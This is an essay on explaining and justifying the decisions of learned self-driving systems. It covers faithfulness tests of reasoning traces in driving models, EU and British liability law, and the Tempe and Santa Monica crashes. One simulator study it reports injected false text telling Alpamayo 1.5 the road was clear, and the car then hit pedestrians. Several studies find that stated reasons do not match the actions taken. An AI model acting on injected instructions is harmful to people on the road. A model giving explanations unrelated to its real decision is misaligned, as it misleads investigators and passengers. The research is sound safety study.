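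No real system learns from cases alone. Its developers choose the features and the design of the network, raters follow instructions, and a language model has also been trained on human writing. Any of these can make the system more likely to learn a sound principle than another that fits the same cases. The system in *RoG-DAgger* seems to have learned a very simple principle, to stop when the road is blocked, and applied it to a scene it had never encountered. Goal functions can also be partly learned from cases, provided that people supply the assumptions the cases lack.

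The narrower claim also applies to human learners. A teenager who watched traffic for years without any instruction could conclude that the real speed limit is about 36 mph wherever the sign says 30. Driving instructors prevent this by telling learners that the other drivers are wrong. A developer also has to decide whether the drivers in the recordings are right, and one who trains on the recordings without deciding accepts 36 mph as correct by default.

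## Getting an explanation out of a learned driver

Once a developer has decided how a car ought to drive, somebody still has to find out why it drove as it did. Suppose a car brakes as it approaches a zebra crossing at 25 mph, where a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb. An explanation might be that the part of the camera image showing the pedestrian raised the network's braking output, and that the car would have kept going if the pedestrian had not been there. A justification might be that, under the Highway Code, drivers should give way to people waiting at a zebra crossing, and that the car had room to stop safely.

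Either account can be true without the other. The network may have braked only because the cars in the recordings usually slowed down there. The braking would still be justified, since the pedestrian was there and the rule applied. But the engineers would want to know why it braked, because the same car might not brake for someone waiting at a crossing where the recorded cars rarely stopped.

Finding out is hard, because an engineer can't simply read the cause off from billions of weights.

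### Rules and heat maps

The rule-extraction software that Goodall hoped for takes many situations and the network's action in each, and produces a short list of rules that matches as many of those actions as possible. Its usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of situations in which the rules and the network give the same action.

High fidelity can be misleading when the important actions are rare. If a car has to brake hard in one situation out of 1,000, a rule never to brake hard agrees with the network 99.9% of the time. The rules Veronese and colleagues extracted from their simulated car had a similar gap, since they left out obstacles.

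A heat map covers a single decision, colouring each region of one image by how much it mattered to the trained network's output. One way to make the map is to calculate, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. Another is to display the network's attention, the weights it uses to combine information from different parts of its input.

A network may attend to part of an image without that part influencing its output. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, covered up the highlighted regions one at a time and checked whether the steering changed. Some regions made no difference, so they removed these from the attention map. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some popular methods for making saliency maps produced much the same map after a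 network's weights were replaced with random ones. Those maps mostly showed the outlines of objects in the picture.

Even an accurate heat map shows only which part of the image was important. If it highlights a pedestrian at a crossing, the network may have reacted to her posture, her distance from the kerb or simply the presence of a person.

### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation is more specific, for example: "The car would not have braked had the pedestrian faced away." To find one, a program takes the situation $s$ and searches for the most similar situation $s'$ in which the network acts differently:

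$$\min_{s'}\ d(s,s')\quad\text{such that}\quad \pi_\theta(s')\neq\pi_\theta(s)$$

Here $d$ measures how much the two situations differ, and $\pi_\theta$ is the network, as before. Anyone with access to the network can run it on the altered scene to check the result.

There may be several such changes. Perhaps the car would also have kept going if the pedestrian had stood half a metre further back, or if she had worn a dark coat. All three statements can be true, and a manufacturer could publish the one about her posture and omit the one about her coat. The choice of $d$ also matters because it determines which changes count as small.

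The altered scene also has to look real, or the network may react to the alteration itself. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) erased objects from camera images. They had five people rate the output of three editing programs and chose the one that averaged 4.61 out of 5 and also removed shadows and reflections. They then discarded any scene in which a trace of the object remained, such as the red glare from an erased car's tail lights.

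### Text written afterwards

A language model can also write an explanation after the event. It takes the images and the path the car drove and writes a sentence such as "The car slowed because a pedestrian was waiting to cross." If the language model has no access to the driving network, it can only write what an intelligent bystander would guess.

Checking such texts for plausibility doesn't solve the problem. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write explanations for about 50,000 recorded driving situations. The model received the images, a scene description and the path the human driver then took, much as Gemini did for Huang and colleagues' data set. Human experts reviewed about 5,000 of the explanations and sent back two. They could confirm that the explanations made sense, but they couldn't know what the drivers had been thinking.

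### Writing the reason before the path

Some recent driving models write a reasoning trace and then use it as an input when they calculate the path. This improves on text written afterwards because the trace can influence the path. The best-documented examples are NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, introduced in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025).

An Alpamayo model has two main parts. A vision-language model takes in the camera images, the car's recent motion and any route instructions, and writes a short trace such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane." A second network, the action expert, then starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into accelerations and curvatures for roughly the next six seconds. On the hardware NVIDIA tested, the whole process took 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the trace.

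*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the action expert has access to everything the vision-language model has stored at each layer, including the images and the car's motion as well as the text. Information about a pedestrian can therefore affect the planned path without passing through the trace's sentence about her. The design allows the trace to be the real reason for the path but does not ensure that it is.

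NVIDIA reports that the traces improve driving. On difficult recordings, the best of six proposed paths had an average error of 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 for a model trained on paths alone. In 75 hard simulated scenes, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. But this doesn't show that the car uses its trace when it drives, because learning to write reasons may have changed what the network detects. Huang and colleagues found that training on reasons improved planning even with the text switched off.

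### Where the reasons come from

Alpamayo learned to write traces from about 700,000 labelled video segments. NVIDIA designed its labelling method to avoid the common mistake of giving a reason the driver couldn't yet have known about. Annotators first watch only the two seconds before a decision and list what might have caused it. They then watch the next six seconds and discard the segment if the driving was illegal or unsafe. Otherwise, they choose at most one speed decision and one steering decision from a fixed list of 15, and write a sentence connecting these to the causes they listed.

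People label or check about a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 label the rest by a similar procedure. To assess the results, NVIDIA had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples, and its answers matched human evaluators' answers 92% of the time. In this assessment, the structured traces scored more than twice as high on cause and effect as free-form ones.

These reasons are still an observer's. Under the guidelines, annotators should prefer the immediate cause, so if a car is queuing at a red light, they should cite the stopped car ahead and not the light. This convention is sensible, but a model that learns it will mention the car ahead even when the red light influenced its braking more.

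### Rewarding agreement

Training a model to imitate labelled traces is not enough to make its planned path match its text. In NVIDIA's example, a model wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but planned a path that stopped halfway and never set off again. NVIDIA therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards consistency. A program converts the planned path into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compares them with the actions described in the trace. The reward is 1 if speed and steering both match, and 0 if either doesn't or the program can't interpret the text.

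Two other rewards concern the quality of the trace, which a large model grades from 0 to 5 against a reference, and the safety of the path. NVIDIA tested combinations of them on a small version of the model with half a billion weights:

| Training | Grade for the trace (0 to 5) | Consistency of trace and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reward for the trace | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
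| With rewards for trace and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With all three rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

In the second row, rewarding the trace alone raised its grade by almost half but made it agree less with the car's own path, so an explanation that sounds good may not match what the car does. The consistency reward corrected this, although about one trace in six still failed to match. The agreement score uses the same kind of matching as the reward, so the model may partly have learned to phrase its traces in ways the program accepts.

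A more serious limitation is that the program compares actions, not reasons. The explanation "Slow down because of the pedestrian" counts as consistent whenever the car slows down, even if the network was reacting to something else. The text and the path can also agree without the text influencing the path, since both come from the same images.

### Driving without the trace

To find out whether a trace is faithful, researchers have to alter or remove it and see whether the planned path changes. Song and colleagues first left the trace out. They trained several versions of three vision-language models, including Qwen2.5-VL, and tested them on 200 situations from each of 14 types. None of the models is from the Alpamayo family. The table shows the Qwen results, first for how closely the planned path matched the recorded one over three seconds, then for driving in a simulator.

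| What the model worked with | Score against recording | Score in simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, motion and route data, trace | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Cameras, motion and route data | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Motion and route data only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Cameras and trace only | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Removing either the reasoning trace or the cameras made no difference. Scores stayed above 92 when Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the trace with an incompatible one from another situation. They conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't produce the plan.

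The result partly reflects a weakness in the test. If a model can score 92.5 without seeing the road, most of the situations must require little more than continuing as before, so a useful trace would have had little chance to help. The scores are also averages, so a path could change without changing the score much.

In another experiment, which is harder to dismiss, they mirrored the car's recent sideways motion in the data, so a car that had been moving left appeared to have been moving right. The planned path also switched direction. In every sample they inspected, the trace still correctly justified the original manoeuvre and so contradicted the planned path.

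### Nonsense that works as well as reasons

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber replaced the traces of three models in the CARLA simulator (*VLADriveBench*, 2026). They first fed each model's own trace back in through the same procedure. This changed nothing, so any later effects had to come from the new text.

ORION seemed the most trustworthy of the three at first, because its stated intention was compatible with its action along 74% to 100% of the road, depending on the scene. Nguyen and colleagues then took a trace that had made ORION brake and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. The inserted trace shortened the distance ORION planned to travel over three seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres. A string consisting only of "depicts", a word that appeared in all of ORION's traces on that road, shortened it by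 0.85 metres.

ORION's text evidently influences its path, but not through what the text means. An instruction to accelerate even made the car brake more. The text and actions agreed closely because both depended on the same scene.

In Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to R1, the meaning of the trace did affect the driving. Inserting a sentence about a pedestrian shortened the planned distance over two seconds by 0.35 metres, and inserting an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The effect accumulated as the car drove, and after 5.9 seconds with traces about a non-existent car ahead, it had covered 20 metres less than normal. Yet Alpamayo 1.5 sometimes scored very badly on the measure of agreement on which ORION did so well, with a low of 13% on the approach to a stopped car. The car tended to slow to a crawl early, while the model kept generating traces that called for slowing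 down.

A test of agreement alone would therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order. These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads, because Alpamayo had never trained on CARLA's images and so may have relied more on the text.

### Reversing the decision

Manalu and colleagues reduced that problem by testing the Alpamayo models on 349 real driving events in the format the models were built for. They also tested AutoVLA on these events and on 799 scenes from another data set, and ORION on those 799 scenes. They edited each model's own trace in several ways, such as deleting it, changing its decision, or inserting a decision from another scene.

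Any change of wording can disturb a network a little, so they also had a language model paraphrase each trace without changing its meaning. They then calculated

$$\Delta = D(\text{path with edited trace},\ \text{original path}) - D(\text{path with paraphrase},\ \text{original path})$$

where $D$ is the average distance between two paths. The table gives the average $\Delta$ in metres. For comparison, the last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked out the cameras.

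| Model | Trace deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, real events | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected ORION and AutoVLA more than changing its meaning did. Changes in meaning consistently affected Alpamayo 1.5, but even rewriting the decision moved its path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. Deleting its trace had hardly more effect than paraphrasing it. This is probably because the images already contain most of what a correct trace would add, so the text makes a visible difference mainly when it conflicts with them.

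The comparison between the two Alpamayo models suggests that the connection can be trained. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released version of R1 they tested had not gone through reinforcement learning, whereas 1.5 had. The consistency figures in NVIDIA's paper therefore don't describe this version of R1. Nguyen and colleagues also found effects three to five times weaker in R1 than in 1.5. But it isn't certain what made the connection stronger, because Manalu and colleagues list reinforcement learning as the only difference between the models, while Nguyen and colleagues report that 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data.

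### Left, right and the missing object

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited traces describe the car's own path. They selected the cases in which the trace described an upcoming move to the left or right and checked whether the planned path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 cases on one data set and 66 of 74 on the other. Alpamayo-R1 matched in 59 of 121 cases and Alpamayo 1.5 in 71 of 155, both no better than chance.

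The Alpamayo result may be less damning than it looks. Its traces often describe a "nudge", which NVIDIA defines as a temporary shift to get round something before returning to the original position. A car can nudge left for two seconds and still end up slightly to the right of where it started, especially on a bend. AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended about 7 metres apart on the first data set, so many of them must have been turns, which are much easier to classify. Comparing the paths at the moment of the nudge would be a fairer test. Still, Manalu and colleagues show individual cases in which the path clearly contradicts the text.

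Erasing objects gave a more encouraging result. For each of three models, Manalu and colleagues took 104 to 164 instances and removed the object that the trace had named as important, such as a stopped truck. The new traces no longer mentioned the missing object, so the traces depend at least partly on what is in the scene. But the new path did not always follow the new trace, and they don't report how often it failed to.

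### How much the text should count

If a trace influences the path, a false trace can cause an accident. Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles on the simulated road and continuously told Alpamayo 1.5 in text that the road was clear and that it should accelerate. Alpamayo hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. It stopped every time for a stationary car that filled the lane, apparently because the car was too obvious to ignore. Without the false text, it had stopped for all of these obstacles.

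The traces that models generate themselves can be wrong too. Seo and Joa cite a study by Mayumu and colleagues in which fewer than half of a driving model's traces matched the scene. They also show a case where Alpamayo 1.5 generated a trace calling for a lane change when there was no lane to change to, and planned a path to match.

To limit the damage, their controller sets the influence of the text separately at each step of refining the path. It calculates one direction of change with the trace, $v_{\text{with}}$, and one without it, $v_{\text{without}}$. It then combines them:

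$$v = v_{\text{without}} + w\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}})$$

With $w = 0$ the trace has no influence, and with $w = 1$ the model works as NVIDIA built it. Seo and Joa tried every available weight at each step in 120 training scenes, completed the path each time and compared it with the recorded drive. They then trained small networks to predict which weight would work best at each step. The table shows the results for 300 other scenes in a simulator built from real drives. A scene counts as passed if the car stays on the road and causes no collision.

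| Weight of the trace | Scenes passed | Collisions the car caused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 243 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 254 | 10 |
| 1 | 252 | 13 |
| Adjusted at each step | 262 | 7 |

Each scene was run only once, so a difference of ten passes could partly be luck. But the pattern is plausible, since the trace seems to help somewhat and the best policy is to trust it selectively. That selective trust makes the trace a less reliable explanation. When the controller gives the trace less weight because it is probably misleading, a passenger can still read the same confidently worded sentence, though it now has less influence on the car's path. A developer could reduce the problem by storing the weights and both directions with the trace, which would show how much the text had contributed.

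### How people receive explanations

Passengers can't run such tests. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Koo and colleagues had 64 people drive a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. Participants preferred messages that gave only the reason for braking, such as an obstacle ahead. Messages that only announced the braking led to poor driving. Participants drove most safely when they heard both, but found this more unpleasant. They were all still driving the car, so the findings may not apply to passengers.

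More specific explanations don't necessarily make passengers feel safer. In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), Omeiza and colleagues compared vague and specific spoken explanations with 39 people in a physical driving simulator. Both kinds made participants feel about equally safe, but only the specific ones affected how much they wanted to take over the driving.

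People trust a car less when they notice that its explanation is wrong. Kaufman and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, gave 232 people explanations with and without errors for simulated rides. The errors lowered people's comfort, their satisfaction and their opinion of the car's driving, even though the driving was identical in both cases.

A false explanation that nobody can detect is likely to increase trust, though the clearest evidence comes from outside driving. In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed people with legal knowledge a program for bail decisions that used race and gender. Participants were far more willing to trust it when the explanation left these out and cited related but acceptable-looking features. A passenger would probably notice if the trace described a left turn while the car turned right, but she could not tell if the trace mentioned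 a pedestrian when the car actually braked because it always brakes there.

### Whether the reasons are the operative ones

Reed and colleagues' claim about explanation is no longer true if it means that a system that has learned from examples can't give reasons. Alpamayo gives reasons in real time, and they usually sound sensible.

Whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its action depends on the model. In ORION they are not, since its path responds more strongly to a string of meaningless words than to a coherent reasoning trace. In Alpamayo 1.5 they have some influence, since changing the stated decision changes the path in the expected direction. But the trace is only one influence among several, and often a minor one, so an investigator would be wrong to treat it as a complete account of the decision. The trace's influence differs between models with almost the same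 design, which suggests that it depends on training and is not fixed by the fact that the system learned from examples.

A learned driver's explanations shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than people's unless there is a good reason. Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. They said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. Human drivers' accounts of why they braked may be no more reliable.

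Engineers can repeat a network's decision, which they can't do with a human driver's. For the car at the zebra crossing, they could erase the pedestrian from the images and leave the trace unchanged, then restore her and delete the sentence about her from the trace, and see which change stops the car from braking. The result would explain the braking better than anything the car wrote at the time. They would need the original images, the same version of the software and the random numbers it used to calculate the path.

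## Justifying a decision to investigators and courts

After a crash, the people who demand an explanation of the car's decision are seldom its engineers. Accident investigators want to prevent the next crash, and a safety regulator has to decide whether similar cars can stay on the road. An injured person wants compensation, and a prosecutor has to prove that a person or a company committed an offence. These groups need different evidence, and only some need to know what happened inside the network.

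### Negligence and intention

Reed and colleagues were mainly worried about fault-based law, under which an injured person may have to prove that somebody was negligent and that the negligence caused the injury. With a human driver, the court looks at a few seconds of driving. If the car learned from cases, the negligent act may have happened months earlier, when somebody chose the training data or approved a software release. The claimant would have to trace the car's late braking back to that decision through a network that nobody can interpret. A civil claimant usually has to show only that something is more likely than not, but Reed and colleagues still expected claimants with serious injuries to demand the car's algorithms as well as its data.

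In a criminal case, the accused may deny the act, the intention or both. Some offences are easy to prove. For speeding, the prosecution only has to prove how fast the car was going, and an automated vehicle records its own speed.

Careless driving is harder to judge from behaviour alone. The test compares the driving with that of a competent and careful driver, but section 3ZA of the Road Traffic Act also takes account of circumstances "shown to have been within the knowledge of the accused". A driver who has seen children on the pavement has to take more care than one who could not have known about them. The nearest equivalent for a machine is what its sensors and software detected, so applying the test can require examining the vehicle's internal data.

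Intention is different, because courts don't attribute it to a neural network and would look instead at the intentions of the people who built it. Design documents would show, for example, that Tesla's rolling stops were deliberate. If a network had learned the same behaviour from recordings, a prosecutor would want to know whether anyone had noticed it and released the software anyway. Test reports and emails would be better evidence of that than the network's weights.

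### Europe's new rules on defective products

European product law has allowed claims without proof of negligence since 1985, but claimants have had to prove a defect and its link to the damage. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) keeps that requirement and makes it easier to meet. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. A car that entered service earlier stays under the 1985 directive, even if it crashes in 2030.

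Software now counts as a product. A company that builds a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a robotaxi operator can be liable even if it never sells a car. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider whether it can keep learning after its release and whether it has been recalled.

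Suppose an automated car brakes too late for a cyclist in Lyon. The cyclist first has to present enough facts to make the claim plausible, perhaps with a bystander's video. The manufacturer must then disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the evidence in an easily understandable form. A file of several billion weights would not meet that requirement. The manufacturer only has to disclose evidence it has, so the cyclist can't obtain camera images that the car did not save.

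The court must presume that the car was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The car did not comply with a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The car obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

Once the cyclist has established a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

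A further presumption is particularly well suited to neural networks. It applies if the claimant faces excessive difficulties, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that a defect or its causal link to the damage is likely. The court must then presume what the claimant could not fully prove. This helps most in countries with a demanding standard of proof. A German civil judge must normally be fully convinced, so having to show only that a defect or causal link is likely makes the claimant's task much easier. In Ireland, where a claimant wins by showing that something is more likely than not, the presumption may change little.

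The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions, and an explanation of the late braking that stands up to testing would help it do so. Reed and colleagues expected an inscrutable network to make proof harder for whoever has to prove a case, and under the new rules that will more often be the manufacturer.

The directive also limits the manufacturer's defences. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A company might argue this about an obscure flaw in a large network, but the standard is the objective state of knowledge, not what the company itself found. Member states can also remove this defence for certain products. The manufacturer cannot argue that the car was in order when it left the factory if its own software update introduced the defect. The release that led Waymo's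 cars to drive past school buses would be an example if it had happened in Europe. A badly parked lorry that hid the cyclist would not reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the cyclist's own fault could.

### The AI Act and the British Acts

The EU's AI Act does much less here. As adopted in 2024, it classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment. But Article 2(2) exempts vehicles covered by EU type-approval, the official clearance of a model for sale, from nearly all the resulting duties. The European Commission only has to take the Act's requirements, such as automatic logging and human oversight, into account when it writes future technical rules for vehicles. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for a separate list of uses that includes credit scoring and recruitment, so an injured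 pedestrian can't use it to find out why a car failed to stop.

In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person doesn't have to prove negligence or a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, and nobody has to establish what was wrong with the car until it does.

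The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives while the system is in control. The company faces regulatory penalties instead, and it can commit an offence by withholding safety information or giving safety information that is false. Under the Act, statutory inspectors will investigate incidents to reduce future risk, not to establish blame.

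Most of this is not yet in operation. The government has been aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027, and the statement of safety principles was still a draft in September 2026. A company could meet the careful and competent standard using only evidence about behaviour.

### What the recorders keep

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. It requires a data storage system that records when the automation was switched on or off, signalled the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision. The memory must hold 2,500 time-stamped entries, which should cover about six months of use. A separate event data recorder, like those in ordinary cars, saves a few seconds of speed and braking data around a crash.

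Together these devices show who was driving and how the car moved. They can show why the system switched off, for example because the driver turned the wheel, but not why it chose one path over another. The draft UN regulation on automated driving systems would extend the recording duty to other kinds of automated driving and require manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service and report safety problems.

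A European claimant has three years to start proceedings after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, so the six months of entries may be gone before the case begins. A robotaxi company's own logs contain much more, but the company decides how long to keep them unless a law or regulator requires otherwise.

Regulators also depend on companies to hand over the evidence they have. In 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a woman 20 feet after a human driver had struck her, according to Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). Cruise's report to NHTSA left out the dragging, although the car's cameras had recorded it. The company later admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

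### Five seconds in Tempe

The best-known reconstruction of an automated vehicle's internal processing concerns a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car with an operator at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's logs, and its 2019 report set out how the software had interpreted her:

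| Seconds before impact | What the software recorded |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | First detection, as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object |
| 2.6 | A bicycle |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path; too late to steer round it |
| 0.2 | The car sounds a warning and begins to slow down |

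The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it finally detected an emergency, it did nothing for one second because Uber had added a delay to prevent hard braking at false alarms.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph and hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Without the one-second delay, it would have started braking 1.2 seconds before the impact. At 7 metres per second squared, the limit Uber had set, it would have slowed to roughly 17 mph by the time it reached her. Uber later removed the delay and changed the software so that it kept an object's history.

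The legal proceedings hardly depended on these findings. The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no trial tested whether the software was defective.

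### The same crash with a learned driver

Uber's log contained words like "vehicle" and "bicycle" because engineers had built separate modules that passed such classifications to each other. A network trained end to end doesn't need these classifications. Its record might consist of the camera images, the car's speed and the planned path at each moment, plus millions of unnamed internal values if the engineers had saved them. From this record, investigators could see that the planned path led straight through Herzberg until just before the impact, but not whether she had been misclassified as a bicycle, a mistake the network might never have made.

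Many end-to-end systems also output a list of detected objects, to help with training or to display to passengers. This list would resemble Uber's log, but the path may not depend on it. The same is true of a reasoning trace, unless tests have shown that it influences the path.

However, investigators could run the network again on altered versions of the scene, for example by adding a crosswalk, removing the bicycle or turning night into day. Suppose the network brakes in time in 950 of 1,000 versions with a crosswalk, but in only 300 of 1,000 without one. This would establish much the same thing as the NTSB's finding about crosswalks, even though the network has no readable code. If the developer had kept the training cases, investigators could then search them for people crossing outside crosswalks to find out where the weakness came from.

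Repairing the network would be less certain to work than deleting a one-second delay, because the developer would have to add cases, retrain the network and test whether it had learned the right thing from them. The investigation would also need better records than the minimum set by UN Regulation 157, which requires the car to identify its software version but not to save the images.

### An attentive driver in Santa Monica

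Waymo defended its car's response in the Santa Monica collision with the nine-year-old girl by comparing impact speeds. It said its car braked from 17 mph and hit her at under 6 mph, while a modelled attentive driver braking from the same speed would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) describes the model as peer-reviewed.

Waymo needed only the positions and movements of the car and the girl to make this comparison. The result would have been the same if the car had braked for a shadow or somebody in a control room had pressed a button. The comparison can therefore justify the outcome against a standard, but it doesn't explain the decision.

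*Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that the 14 mph came from the company's older model. This was presumably NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) presented two peer-reviewed papers on the method, including one on how quickly such a driver responds. The simulation puts this driver in the car's place at the same speed and applies the brakes after the response time.

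Waymo's statement doesn't include the response time or the braking force, but we can roughly estimate the difference by assuming that both the car and the modelled driver brake at 0.8 g, or 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity. To slow from 17 to 6 mph, the car must have started braking about 10.6 feet before the impact. The driver, who only slows to 14 mph, started about 3.9 feet before it. A car travelling at 17 mph covers the 6.7 feet between those points in 0.27 seconds, so if both brake at 0.8 g, Waymo's whole advantage in this comparison comes from braking about that much earlier.

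The modelled driver could also have been going more slowly in the first place. If the girl appears at a distance $D$ and the driver responds after a time $t$, the earlier braking formula becomes

$$v_{\text{hit}}^2 = v_0^2 - 2a\,(D - v_0 t)$$

where $v_0$ is the approach speed and $a$ is the braking. With a response time of 0.8 seconds, Waymo's figure of 14 mph implies a distance of about 24 feet. The same driver at other approach speeds would do as follows:

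| Approach speed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | 9 mph |
| 14 mph | 4 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time |

A person with ordinary reactions who approached at 14 mph would have hit the girl more gently than the car did. The calculation doesn't account for her continued movement, and different assumptions would change the figures somewhat. But slowing by about 3 mph would have achieved roughly as much as the car's faster response.

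### What a careful driver would have expected

Whether a careful driver would have slowed down depends on the surroundings. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from March, reports that the automated car had just dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school and turned left. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and ran across the road from behind the SUV ahead of it. The automated car was therefore passing a line of stationary cars beside a school at 8:30 am, when children were arriving.

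The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was therefore probably speeding moments before the crash, but this doesn't follow from the published figures. If the car braked over the last 10 feet, it had about 30 feet to go from 15 to 17 mph. That takes an acceleration of about 0.07 g, which is gentle and plausible for a car pulling away after a turn. The car's speed log would show whether it exceeded 15 mph before leaving the zone.

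According to Fox News' *Driverless Waymo vehicle strikes child in California* (2026), Santa Monica police said the girl had entered the road outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. This could matter in a dispute over compensation, but it is a weaker defence of the car's approach speed, because children near schools often cross in the wrong place and a careful driver allows for that.

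The verdict also depends on which human driver the car is compared with. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, an academic at the University of San Francisco points out that many people speed in school zones and that a faster car would have caused a much more severe collision. Waymo's car did very well compared with those drivers, and better than an attentive driver approaching at the same speed. But the law expects a careful and competent driver to choose a suitable speed before anything happens, as well as to pay attention.

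In June, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, or Reference Driver, a model developed with Delft University of Technology that could address this. NIEON mainly estimates when a person would react. ReD also simulates how the driver revises expectations as the scene unfolds, chooses between braking and swerving, and avoids some conflicts by anticipating them. Waymo could use it to estimate how fast a careful driver would have passed the queue of cars, but the announcement contains no result for Santa Monica.

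Any answer would still depend on how much risk the modelled driver accepts, and Waymo, whose car is under investigation, helped to build the standard. Waymo says it is working with regulators and standards bodies towards a consensus. It has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can examine the model, but they would need Waymo's recordings to apply it to this collision.

### What the investigators asked for

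In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the investigation on 28 January, NHTSA asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver at 17 mph does not answer that question if 17 mph was too fast.

The agency then requested video of the collision and a brief explanation of the decision-making that led to it. If the video did not make the car's behaviour fully clear, Waymo was to add views of what the system had perceived and planned. NHTSA also asked how the cars recognise school zones, children and groups of children. The regulator may well have received an explanation, but outsiders cannot check it because the spaces for the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

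By March, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause. In November, The Straits Times mentioned NHTSA's investigation without reporting an outcome. Neither agency has publicly accepted or rejected the comparison with an attentive driver.

### Where inner reasons count

Many legal questions about a crash need no account of the network's reasoning. Others need one, or at least a good substitute:

| Question | Evidence that can settle it |
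|---|---|
| Did the car break the speed limit? | Its recorded speed |
| Does a British insurer have to pay? | Whether the car was driving itself and caused the accident |
| Was the car defective under EU law? | Often its behaviour, compared with the safety people can expect |
| Was the car careful enough, given what it had detected? | Its behaviour and a record of what it detected |
| Was the sensor or the driving software at fault? | The internal cause |
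| How can the developer prevent a repetition? | The internal cause, or many controlled tests |
| Did anyone intend the behaviour or knowingly accept it? | The company's documents and test results |

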